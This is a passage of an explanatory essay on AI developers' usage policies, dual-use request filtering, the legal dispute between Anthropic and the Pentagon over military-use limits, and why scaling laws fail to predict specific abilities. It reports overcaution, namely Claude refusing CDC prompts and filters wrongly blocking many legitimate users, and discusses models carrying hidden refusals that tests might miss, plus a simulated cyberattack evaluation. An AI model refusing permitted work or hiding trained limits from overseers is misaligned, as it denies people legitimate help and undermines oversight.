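| Sexual content | No general ban on adult material | Bans all sexually explicit content | Bans sexually explicit content |

OpenAI has moved from banning military work towards permitting it with approval. Klyman notes that in January 2024 the company reportedly deleted a line prohibiting "military and warfare" uses. Its current policy allows national security work that the company has approved, and its principles do not rule out offensive military operations or help with choosing targets.

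The fourth developer, xAI, makes the chatbot Grok and now publishes its policy under the name SpaceXSI. xAI's January 2025 policy prohibited customers from developing biological weapons, chemical weapons and weapons of mass destruction, a narrower list than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. In the current policy, which took effect on 14 August, SpaceXSI (2026) aims to "maximize your control over how you use our Service". OpenAI's policy includes almost the same phrase before a long list of prohibitions, so such statements reveal little about how strict a developer is.

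Anthropic and OpenAI both banned political campaigning in 2024, but their rules now differ. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), which took effect that September, narrowed the company's broad ban to uses that deceive voters, disrupt elections or target voters. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* still prohibit campaign messages at scale, even honest ones that a person checks before sending. A candidate may use ChatGPT to draft a speech but not to turn it into 50 emails for different groups of voters. Anthropic's and Google's published rules would probably allow those emails if they were truthful and disclosed who sent them.

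OpenAI says its limits are meant to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI. This reason depends partly on how much AI-written messages sway voters, so better evidence could strengthen or weaken it. The limits may also favour candidates who can afford staff to write their emails.

A developer's product may not match its policy on sexual content. In October 2025, Sam Altman announced an "adult mode" for ChatGPT that would have produced erotica for verified adults. Thubron (2026) reported in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* that OpenAI later put it on indefinite hold. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*, the company told Axios that it still believed in "treating adults like adults" but needed more time to get the experience right. OpenAI also had a practical problem, since some adults complained that its age-prediction system misclassified them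 as teenagers.

xAI went much further. In July 2025 it released an image and video tool with a "spicy" mode that removed protections on adult content, according to Open Terms Archive's *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK*. From December, media and regulators reported that people were using xAI's tools to make sexualised images of women and girls. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, took action on 12 January 2026. Two days later xAI announced that it had blocked Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, as Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reported.

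That change applied to pictures of real people, not to sexual content in general. Later that month, Common Sense Media (2026), a non-profit that reviews media for families, reported that Grok's companion characters engaged in uncensored erotic roleplay. It also found that even companions designed for teenagers could produce explicit content after prolonged use.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reserve the right to make exceptions. OpenAI grants them to particular partners, and Anthropic can adapt its restrictions for government customers. Google allows exceptions in education, science and art, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. In *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, which announced the current version, Google said it had added these exceptions but no new prohibitions.

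Exceptions make the policies more sensible because people may want similar images for different purposes, such as a museum exhibit or pornography. But exceptions also make the policies less informative, because a private contract may allow what the published policy forbids, and the public may never see the contract. The Intercept (2026) made a similar complaint about OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, noting that the company offered no proof that the contract contained the limits it described.

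### One request with two purposes

Even a policy that everyone accepts can be hard to apply, because well-meaning people and criminals sometimes ask for the same thing. Knowledge that serves both is called dual-use. For example, a programmer who maintains a piece of software might ask an AI system to find its security flaws in order to fix them, and a thief might make the same request in order to break in.

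Almost everyone would want to help the programmer and refuse the thief. The difficulty here is that the developer doesn't know who is asking or why.

Anthropic's policy allows customers to look for flaws in systems they own or operate, in systems whose owner has given permission, and under bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. Requiring authorisation is sensible, but the rule is hard to apply because the model has only the code and whatever the customer writes about it. A thief can claim to own the system, and an honest programmer may not think to mention owning it.

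A developer could compromise by letting the model explain a flaw and suggest a repair but not write a working attack. However, a skilled attacker can learn from the explanation what to target, and defenders sometimes need a working attack to test their repair.

### What a filter costs honest users

Because a filter cannot determine a customer's purpose, it will block some legitimate requests and allow some malicious ones. Suppose a developer receives 100,000 requests about computer security, of which 100 are malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the legitimate ones.

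The filter blocks 95 of the 100 malicious requests. It also blocks 2% of the 99,900 legitimate requests, or 1,998. About 95% of the 2,093 blocked requests therefore come from legitimate users, even though the filter classifies about 98% of all requests correctly. Legitimate requests outnumber malicious ones by 999 to one, so blocking 2% of them produces more blocks than catching 95% of the malicious ones.

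Suppose the developer loosened the filter so that it caught 80% of malicious requests and wrongly blocked only 0.5% of legitimate ones. It would then block about 500 legitimate requests instead of 1,998, but miss 20 malicious ones instead of five. That is one more malicious request let through for about every 100 legitimate requests no longer blocked.

The strict filter is therefore better only if a missed malicious request does at least 100 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. That is surely true of a request that could help someone start an epidemic, but it may not be true of a request to find a flaw in an obscure phone game. The error rates are matters of fact, but comparing the harms requires a value judgement, which the developer currently makes.

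The arithmetic also gives every refusal the same weight. A refusal may delay a student by ten minutes, but it can do much more harm in an emergency, as when commercial filters blocked Hugging Face's attempts to analyse the attack on its servers.

### Access for vetted customers

Developers can improve on this trade-off by finding out who their customers are. Anthropic invites people who do legitimate security or biological research to apply to its Cyber Verification Program or Life Sciences Verification Program. Those it accepts get access with adjusted safeguards. OpenAI similarly reserved GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber abilities for trusted testers.

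In the example with the strict filter, suppose vetted customers send half of the legitimate requests and one of the 100 malicious ones, because somebody has stolen a login. If the developer exempts vetted customers from the filter, wrongful blocks fall from 1,998 to 999. The filter then checks 99 malicious requests and stops about 94, so about one more malicious request gets through than without the exemption.

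But only the vetted customers benefit from that improvement. Everyone else still faces a 2% chance of a wrongful refusal. The developer may also feel freer to tighten the public filter, since its professional customers will no longer complain about it.

Requiring users to prove who they are and why they want access is likely to exclude some people who need the help. A bank's security team can easily provide that proof. A volunteer who maintains open-source software may have no employer to vouch for her, even if the bank uses her software. A student learning to defend computers does not yet have the credentials to qualify. If attackers can use a capable open-weight model, these people face the same threats as the bank but have weaker tools to defend themselves.

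Usage policies can also hinder independent research. Klyman cites a finding that none of seven major developers had comprehensive exemptions for research in their usage policies, so researchers who tested a model's safeguards risked losing their accounts. OpenAI's current policy prohibits "unsolicited safety testing". Vetting researchers could help, but each developer would then choose who may look for its own mistakes.

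Vetting also verifies customers' identities more reliably than their intentions. A trusted company may employ a dishonest engineer, and outsiders may gain access without approval, as an unauthorised group did with Claude Mythos. Vetting works best when the developer has few enough customers to keep monitoring them, but limiting their number also makes access exclusive.

### Where governments draw the line

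Governments could set these limits by law, but they disagree too. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans a short list of practices, including harmful manipulation, unfair "social scoring" of people's behaviour, and predicting whether someone will commit a crime from profiling alone. It also bans inferring people's emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live facial recognition in public only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. The Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

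OpenAI's usage policy contains several of the same prohibitions as the EU AI Act, in nearly the same words, and applies them worldwide. An employer in Texas may not use ChatGPT to infer its workers' emotions, although no general federal law forbids it. The most likely explanation is that it is simpler to have one policy for all customers that satisfies the strictest large market. In effect, European legislators have set some of the terms of use for people who cannot vote for them.

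China's government is more concerned with protecting the state. Klyman reports that official guidance from February 2024 lists 31 risks developers must guard against, including subversion of state power and false information. The developers Baidu and DeepSeek accordingly prohibited content aimed at "overthrowing the socialist system". China also requires companies to act against users who break the law, for example by warning them or suspending their service. In July 2026 it added rules for human-like AI services, a category that Article 5 does not single out.

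Anthropic's policy, by contrast, prohibits customers from using Claude to identify content for a government to censor. A company could hardly use Claude to carry out the Chinese guidance without breaking that rule. Testing would not resolve this conflict, because the two sides want different things.

The US government has mostly avoided listing forbidden uses for private companies. Under voluntary commitments made during the Biden administration, developers agreed to publish which uses were appropriate and which were not, but they could decide this themselves. The Pentagon's "any lawful use" provision, by contrast, gives the seller no say over lawful uses.

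### Should a company set limits for the public?

The main argument against private limits is that nobody elected the people who write them. If OpenAI bans a kind of political message, ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users have no vote on it. OpenAI itself says that accountable democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI, rather than "a small group of private actors". The many rules against competitors also suggest that developers don't write their policies only with the public in mind.

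A company that refuses to sell an AI system for a particular purpose isn't making a law, just as a printer who turns down a pamphlet leaves the author free to take it to another printer. A developer also knows things about its model that a customer doesn't, such as how often it invents facts or ignores instructions. If the developer believes the model will fail dangerously at some task, selling it for that task would be reckless, even if the law allowed the sale and the customer insisted.

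The comparison with a printer is less apt when there are only a few suppliers. If all the leading developers refuse a use, customers have to settle for a weaker model. The refusals then have some of the force of a ban, which is an uncomfortable amount of power for private companies to hold. If only one developer refuses, the customer can go to a rival, and the developer may lose a sale without preventing the use.

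A developer's refusal to allow a use deserves the most weight when it rests on a claim about reliability, because the developer has special knowledge of its system's reliability and can publish its test results for others to check. On questions of value, its staff have no more expertise than anyone else. They may still decline to take part in something they think is wrong, but their objection is a weaker basis for deciding what other people may do.

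Governments have a better claim to decide for the public, although this depends on how they use their authority. OpenAI's principles leave difficult decisions about force and privacy to governments only if those governments answer to their publics and respect the rule of law. They also acknowledge that some laws may need to change before AI is appropriate for a given use. A developer that forbids a use overrides a public decision if a legislature has debated and permitted that use, but not if existing law permits it only because nobody foresaw it.

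## What did the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon settle?

The courts have ruled on how the government may treat a supplier that limits the use of its AI, but not on who should set those limits. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic from military work after the company refused to drop its ban on using its AI for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic argued that existing law permits such surveillance by AI only because nobody foresaw it. In August 2026 a federal judge in California struck down most of the government's measures against the company, and in September an appeals court in Washington upheld a narrower one under a different law.

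### From a $200 million contract to a deadline

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. A Pentagon security agency had vetted the company for 18 months and cleared it for Top Secret work. Throughout this period, Anthropic's usage policy for military customers prohibited both disputed uses. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon had not treated those terms as a security risk.

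That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon said Anthropic would first have to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), autonomous warfare could involve Claude identifying a military target, determining that it met the criteria for an attack, and launching the weapon by itself.

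Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the negotiations, exchanged emails and draft terms from December to March. In January Hegseth ordered that "any lawful use" be put into every AI contract, so an exception for Anthropic would have broken a general rule. On 24 February he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept.

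Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created to keep compromised technology out of government systems, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential. On 26 February Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

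### Reliability, surveillance and the veto

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. Amodei told Michael that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. He said Anthropic based its limits on its knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and was not second-guessing how the Pentagon ran its operations.

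On surveillance, Amodei warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also argued that AI changes what surveillance can do in ways that "existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency might lawfully hold millions of people's travel records, purchases and public posts but lack the analysts to combine them. With a capable model, it could compile a file on each person without breaking any law.

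Anthropic had moral reasons too. It said that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". Greater reliability might resolve its objection to autonomous weapons, but would make the surveillance problem worse because the model would be better at compiling the files.

The Pentagon argued mostly about authority. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The president, unlike Anthropic's executives, commands the armed forces and answers to voters. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made the argument more moderately for the America First Policy Institute, which sided with the Pentagon. He accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objected to the uncertainty created when a company supplies a vital system and reserves control over its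 lawful military uses.

The Pentagon also argued that a model's refusal during combat could get people killed. If a ship's crew were using a model to direct its defences against a swarm of drones, and the model refused the task as forbidden autonomous killing, the crew would have no time to argue or to phone the supplier. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders had proposed such a call at a meeting in December as the way for the Pentagon to get an exception to one of the limits.

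This is a serious concern, but the contract clause would have done little to address it. Anthropic could not watch the military's use of Claude or shut down a model it had delivered, so it could not enforce the two limits in a battle. If Claude did refuse in the middle of an operation, it would be because of its training, which accepting "any lawful use" would not have changed.

### The orders of February and March

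President Trump acted before the deadline, ordering every federal agency at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have barred an army boot supplier from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

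Hegseth then signed two formal designations on the same day, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains. Each relied on a different law, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Year enacted | 2011 | 2018 |
| Who can use it | The Pentagon | Federal agencies generally |
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
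| What that person may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Struck down, 27 August 2026 | Upheld, 25 September 2026 |

Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, Michael had written a memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security.

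### The California ruling

In March, Judge Rita Lin suspended the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the § 3252 designation. In August, she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

Lin's first ground was retaliation. The First Amendment forbids the government to punish people for their speech. Anthropic had to show that its public criticism was a substantial motive for the measures, and the government then had to show that it would have taken them anyway. Lin based her finding of motive on the officials' words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

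The government replied that Anthropic's refusal of the contract term would have led to the same measures even if the company had kept quiet. Lin did not believe this, because the same limits had applied for two years while officials praised Claude, the private negotiations had been respectful, and nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. The government's lawyers had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter its model whatever the contract said. Lin pointed out that, by that argument, Anthropic would have faced the measures even if it had accepted the Pentagon's terms.

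Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by imposing the measures without notice or a chance to respond. A hearing might have made a difference. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic could have explained that this was technically impossible, but it saw the reasoning only after it had sued.

Finally, Lin held that Section 3252 did not cover Anthropic. The law concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system, and she read it as a law against covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits openly. If stubborn bargaining made a supplier an adversary, the law would hardly restrict the Pentagon.

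The Pentagon had also broken its own procedures. The law required Hegseth to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but the record contained no such explanation. Pentagon rules required the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment. Michael, who held a different post and was negotiating the contract, wrote it instead.

Lin regarded the stated security concern as a pretext, and the government's later conduct supports her view. Officials who suspected Anthropic of sabotage would probably not want to use its models. But in April, White House officials were discussing how to work with the company on Claude Mythos, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun to use it.

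Anthropic won only part of its case. Lin rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she dismissed some claims against agencies that had taken no final action. She also stressed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked, so her ruling gave Anthropic no right to sell Claude on its own terms.

### How training became "manipulation"

The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start, and in April it refused to suspend the § 4713 designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war.

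In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation. His argument depends on the word "manipulate". Section 4713 covers the risk that any person may manipulate a product's design to manipulate how it works. The majority took the word to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse tasks such as making biological weapons and to follow a set of written principles it calls a constitution. In the majority's sense, this training manipulates Claude's design. Katsas called such manipulation a "certainty" rather than just a risk, RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports.

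Training Claude to refuse to help a terrorist does not by itself endanger the Pentagon. The majority therefore added that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic would train Claude to refuse military tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted by the contract. The majority cited times Claude had refused government requests, and a dispute over Claude's use in a military operation overseas.

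Anthropic argued that the law was aimed at people with bad motives, because "manipulate" comes after "sabotage" and "maliciously". ETV Bharat reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Ignoring motive makes some sense. A soldier whose equipment fails is in the same danger whether the manufacturer was malicious or principled, and a buyer should not have to prove malice before replacing a product. But the majority's reading is very broad. If a park sign forbade visitors to "vandalise, maliciously damage or otherwise change" the flower beds, a gardener who planted tulips would be changing them, but few people would think the sign was meant for her. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly argues that the court relied on a dictionary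 when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the definition of a supply chain risk. In its summary, the Clearinghouse writes that she thought Anthropic "did fall" within it, but this must be a slip, since that was the majority's view. At the May hearing, she had said she could see no evidence of maliciousness and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*.

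Anthropic's lawyer said at the hearing that an ordinary decision not to buy Claude would have avoided the dispute, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). In California, the government had replied to this point that ordinary purchasing powers might not keep Claude out of subcontractors' work. Lin noted that Michael had not mentioned this problem in his memo, and that existing rules restricted the use of barred subcontractors.

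### Can both rulings stand?

The rulings interpret the two laws in compatible ways. Openly training a model to refuse requests can count as manipulation by "any person" under one law without being subversion by "an adversary" under the other. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because the law in her case had a narrower definition.

The measures also differed in breadth. Lin struck down an order to every federal agency and a ban on private dealings that had nothing to do with the military. The government admitted no law authorised that ban. The D.C. Circuit upheld an exclusion that covers only the Pentagon and work contractors do for it, so a contractor may still use Claude for its other customers.

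The courts' constitutional findings are harder to reconcile. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, while the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. Lin also found that Anthropic had no fair chance to respond, but the D.C. Circuit held that the Pentagon had notified the company promptly and let it contest the decision afterwards, which § 4713 allows in urgent cases.

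Both findings can hold in law, because a narrow exclusion is easier to justify on grounds other than Anthropic's speech than a ban on all business is. But Hegseth signed both designations on the same day during the same dispute, and it seems unlikely that he meant only one of them to punish Anthropic. Lin's account of his motives is more convincing, because it explains the public denunciations and Michael's friendly email. The D.C. Circuit could still be right that the Pentagon had a sufficient separate reason for the narrower measure.

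The rulings are compatible in theory, but the result matters more to Anthropic's customers. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) observes that the government only had to win once. The Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems. Its chief information officer ordered staff to finish the removal within 180 days, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

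### Two incidents, read two ways

The courts also drew different conclusions from the same incidents, including commercial Claude's refusal of some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin found no evidence in the record that the agency suspected malice or even negligence, or that it was unhappy with Anthropic's quick solution. The D.C. Circuit counted refusals of government requests as evidence of risk, although Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that Anthropic later resolved the problems.

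Both readings have some merit. A public health agency probably needs to discuss dangerous diseases, and a model that refuses is not working as it should. But the episode is weak evidence about a military version with different settings, and the quick repair suggests Anthropic was willing to cooperate.

The other incident concerned an overseas operation. RedState reports that Anthropic submitted press articles identifying it as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation while talking to a software company that worked with the Pentagon. Lin could not tell from the record whether the executive was worried about law, morality or Claude's competence. Anthropic did nothing to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to it. The D.C. Circuit treated the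 incident as a dispute over what the contract allowed, and one that left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

### What each side made of the "black box"

Nobody can fully explain why a model such as Claude gives a particular answer, and both sides used this uncertainty to support their case. Anthropic said it could not be sure that Claude would choose targets safely, so the Pentagon should not let Claude choose them. Michael's memo said the Pentagon could not be sure what Anthropic had put into Claude, which made the model a "black box controlled by a hostile party".

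Lin gave the government's argument little weight. By the time she ruled, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test every new version with prompts that imitate real tasks, and the Pentagon decides whether to install it. Every leading model is opaque, so opacity was no reason to single out one supplier.

In Washington, too, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivery. It argued instead that Anthropic might train hidden limits into a future version and that tests might miss them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the court found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

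Tests can miss such limits. If the Pentagon tried 3,000 typical prompts and Claude refused none, it could be about 95% confident that Claude would refuse fewer than one in 1,000 prompts of the same kind. But it would learn almost nothing about refusals that appear only in circumstances it had not tested.

But this argument applies to every supplier, and it also counts against the Pentagon's own plan to use equally opaque models for any lawful purpose. If tests cannot show whether a model will refuse a lawful order, they cannot show whether it will attack the wrong target either.

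Anthropic's position is also awkward. In court it argued that the Pentagon's tests could find hidden flaws, but in the negotiations it said Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons. Both claims could be true if tests work well for familiar tasks but poorly for the confusion of battle. The tests would then offer less protection against a hidden refusal in battle than Anthropic's court argument suggests.

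### The suppliers who said yes

Hegseth could insist on his terms because he had alternatives. At the February meeting, he told Anthropic that the Pentagon had "many other vendors" who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto. Within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon.

OpenAI says it also has limits, including a refusal to support mass domestic surveillance. In an internal memo that later appeared in the press, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater". His description is not sufficient evidence, because he was writing about a rival that had just won over his customer. OpenAI's account is also insufficient without proof of what the contract contains.

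A supplier can accept "any lawful use" and still claim to have limits. It might promise only what the law already requires, which adds no restriction on the Pentagon. Or it might leave the limit out of the contract and build it into the model or its filters. A built-in limit can block requests that a contract term cannot, but it would count as manipulation under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning.

Hegseth's instruction covers every company that sells AI services to the Pentagon, so Google and xAI face the same clause in any new contract. Google has less to give up because its published policy doesn't name weapons. Some OpenAI and Google employees, in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case.

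Because OpenAI was ready to sign, Anthropic's refusal probably changed who supplied the Pentagon more than what the Pentagon could do. The refusal also exposed Anthropic to losses outside the military. More than 100 business customers told the company they were worried about the designation, and one partner replaced Claude with a rival's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures together would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. Its valuation still more than doubled between February and late May. Lin gave little weight to such signs of success because her injunction was protecting the company by then. A smaller supplier that depended on government work might not have survived long enough to get an injunction.

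### Where the case stands

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argues that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor. It also says Hegseth bypassed the law's safeguards and the court ignored evidence of retaliation. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

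Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court will probably agree to a rehearing. He points to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that had favoured the executive branch. Three cases are little evidence for a prediction, but the split between the judges and the majority's broad definition also make a rehearing more plausible.

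The government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Any appeal of her August decision would also go to the Ninth Circuit, so the Supreme Court may eventually have to deal with conflicting accounts of why the government acted.

The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. Such reports could show how often models refuse orders or make dangerous mistakes, but they would not determine which uses to allow.

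### Who may limit military use?

Neither court ordered Anthropic to drop its limits or the Pentagon to accept them. A developer can still refuse to sell on the Pentagon's terms, but it will lose the business and may also receive a damaging designation. The courts did not have to decide whether the government could compel a developer to remove its safeguards, because Hegseth had threatened to do this under the Defense Production Act but chose the designations instead.

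It is also unclear which suppliers are safe from designation. All the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests, which is manipulation in the majority's sense. An agency must still find that excluding a supplier is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but the D.C. Circuit accepted Hegseth's findings on both points. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, complains about this uncertainty in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). A developer could respond by training military models to refuse less, even where a refusal would be wise.

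The judges did not rule on whether Claude is reliable enough to fire a weapon, or on how much surveillance of Americans the law should allow. Independent tests could help assess Claude's reliability. Congress could answer the surveillance question by passing a law on how far agencies may use AI to combine data about Americans, and the law would apply whichever company supplied the model.

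## Why can developers not predict what a new system will do?

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about how Claude would perform in battle, and neither could settle the matter by testing it there. Developers face similar uncertainty with every new model. There are three things they often fail to predict:

- how capable their next model will be
- what an existing model could do if somebody used it differently
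- how a model will behave in a setting unlike those in which they trained and tested it.

Progress on one of these may not help with the others. A developer might predict exactly how well its next model will write software and still not know whether the model will stay within its permissions.

### What scaling laws predict

Developers can predict one quantity very well, a language model's "loss". In pre-training, the model learns to guess the next word of a text, and the loss measures how bad its guesses are on average. Scaling laws are formulas that relate the loss to the size of the model and the amount of data and computing power used to train it. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) note in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that these relationships have held while scale grew more than ten-million-fold. A developer can therefore train some small models, fit a curve to their losses,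 and estimate the loss of a huge model before training it.

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so developers can infer little from it about any particular ability. If only a few hundred words in a million depend on arithmetic, a model could learn to add without noticeably changing its average loss. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) reports that performance across the 202 tasks in a test collection called BIG-Bench tended to improve with scale. On single tasks, however, it could improve gradually, improve abruptly, stay level, get worse or fluctuate.

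Developers can predict that bigger models will perform better overall, but not which particular abilities they will have. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) calls this combination a source of risk. Developers can therefore make progress simply by building bigger models, but they cannot say in advance what dangers those models will bring.

### Sudden abilities or sudden scores?

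Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. One of their examples was arithmetic with three-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (roughly, the number of weights), and then did much better. Google's LaMDA models did not improve until 68 billion. Even someone who had seen the jump in one family of models would have misjudged the size at which it would come in the other.

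Experts have also guessed wrong about why a model failed. GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause and proposed trying a different one. Google's PaLM, a much larger model of broadly the same design, later scored above chance.

In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many such jumps were a "mirage" produced by how researchers marked the tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their argument that if a model gets credit only for a perfect answer, its score can leap while the probability it gives to each correct word rises smoothly. For example, a model that gets four digits of a five-digit sum right scores zero, the same as one that gets none right.

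Wei and colleagues had already raised this possibility. On six tasks with sudden jumps, they found that the loss improved even among small models whose scores were flat. But they thought marking was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tasks.

Later evidence supports some of their doubts. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) re-marked two multiple-choice exams using measures that give partial credit, such as the probability a model assigns to the right answer. Performance still began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level. Partial-credit marking therefore removes some jumps but not all.

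*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) objects instead that the definition of emergence depends on which models people build. If developers had built only large models, nobody would have seen small ones fail, and the same abilities would not have looked emergent.

### A task of 30 steps

A jump in the score may matter to a regulator even if nothing inside the model changed abruptly. Suppose a model must get all 30 steps of a task right and has the same chance, p, of success at each step. It then completes the task with probability p^30. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) explains the mirage argument with a formula of this kind. The last column below shows how long a task the model could complete half the time.

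| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing 30 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | about 7 |
| 95% | 21% | about 14 |
| 99% | 74% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | 97% | about 693 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 95% to 99% can turn it from one that usually fails a multi-step task into one that usually succeeds, even though the gain looks modest on a test of single steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes the same point about longer tasks. Going from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the length of task a model can complete by ten, although such a small gain may look like a sign that progress is running out.

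In real tasks, a model's accuracy can change as the task goes on, and the model sometimes corrects its own mistakes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls independent errors a useful starting assumption but not a confirmed law. It finds that long tasks tend either to go well or to go badly wrong, and that researchers cannot yet reliably predict what causes a model to shift from one to the other.

The arithmetic is still relevant to real tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, tests them on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that a version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. If the steps were equally hard and independent, accuracies of 98.4% and 96.3% per step would produce these results. A difference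 of about two percentage points per step would therefore double the number of successful attacks.

Steady improvement at the individual steps of an attack can therefore produce a sudden rise in completed attacks. Regulators who track only completed attacks may see almost none for years and then many within one generation of models. Tracking individual steps would give them more warning, but only if they already knew which steps a dangerous task required.

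### Can researchers now predict particular abilities?

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them (39%). On the others, performance got worse, changed direction, jumped, showed no trend or was too noisy to extrapolate.

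Small choices by the researchers also mattered. Two studies shared ten tasks but found clearly different trends on three of them. On a test of common sense, for example, scores rose and fell as models improved in one study but followed a clean curve in the other. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better methods may overcome these difficulties.

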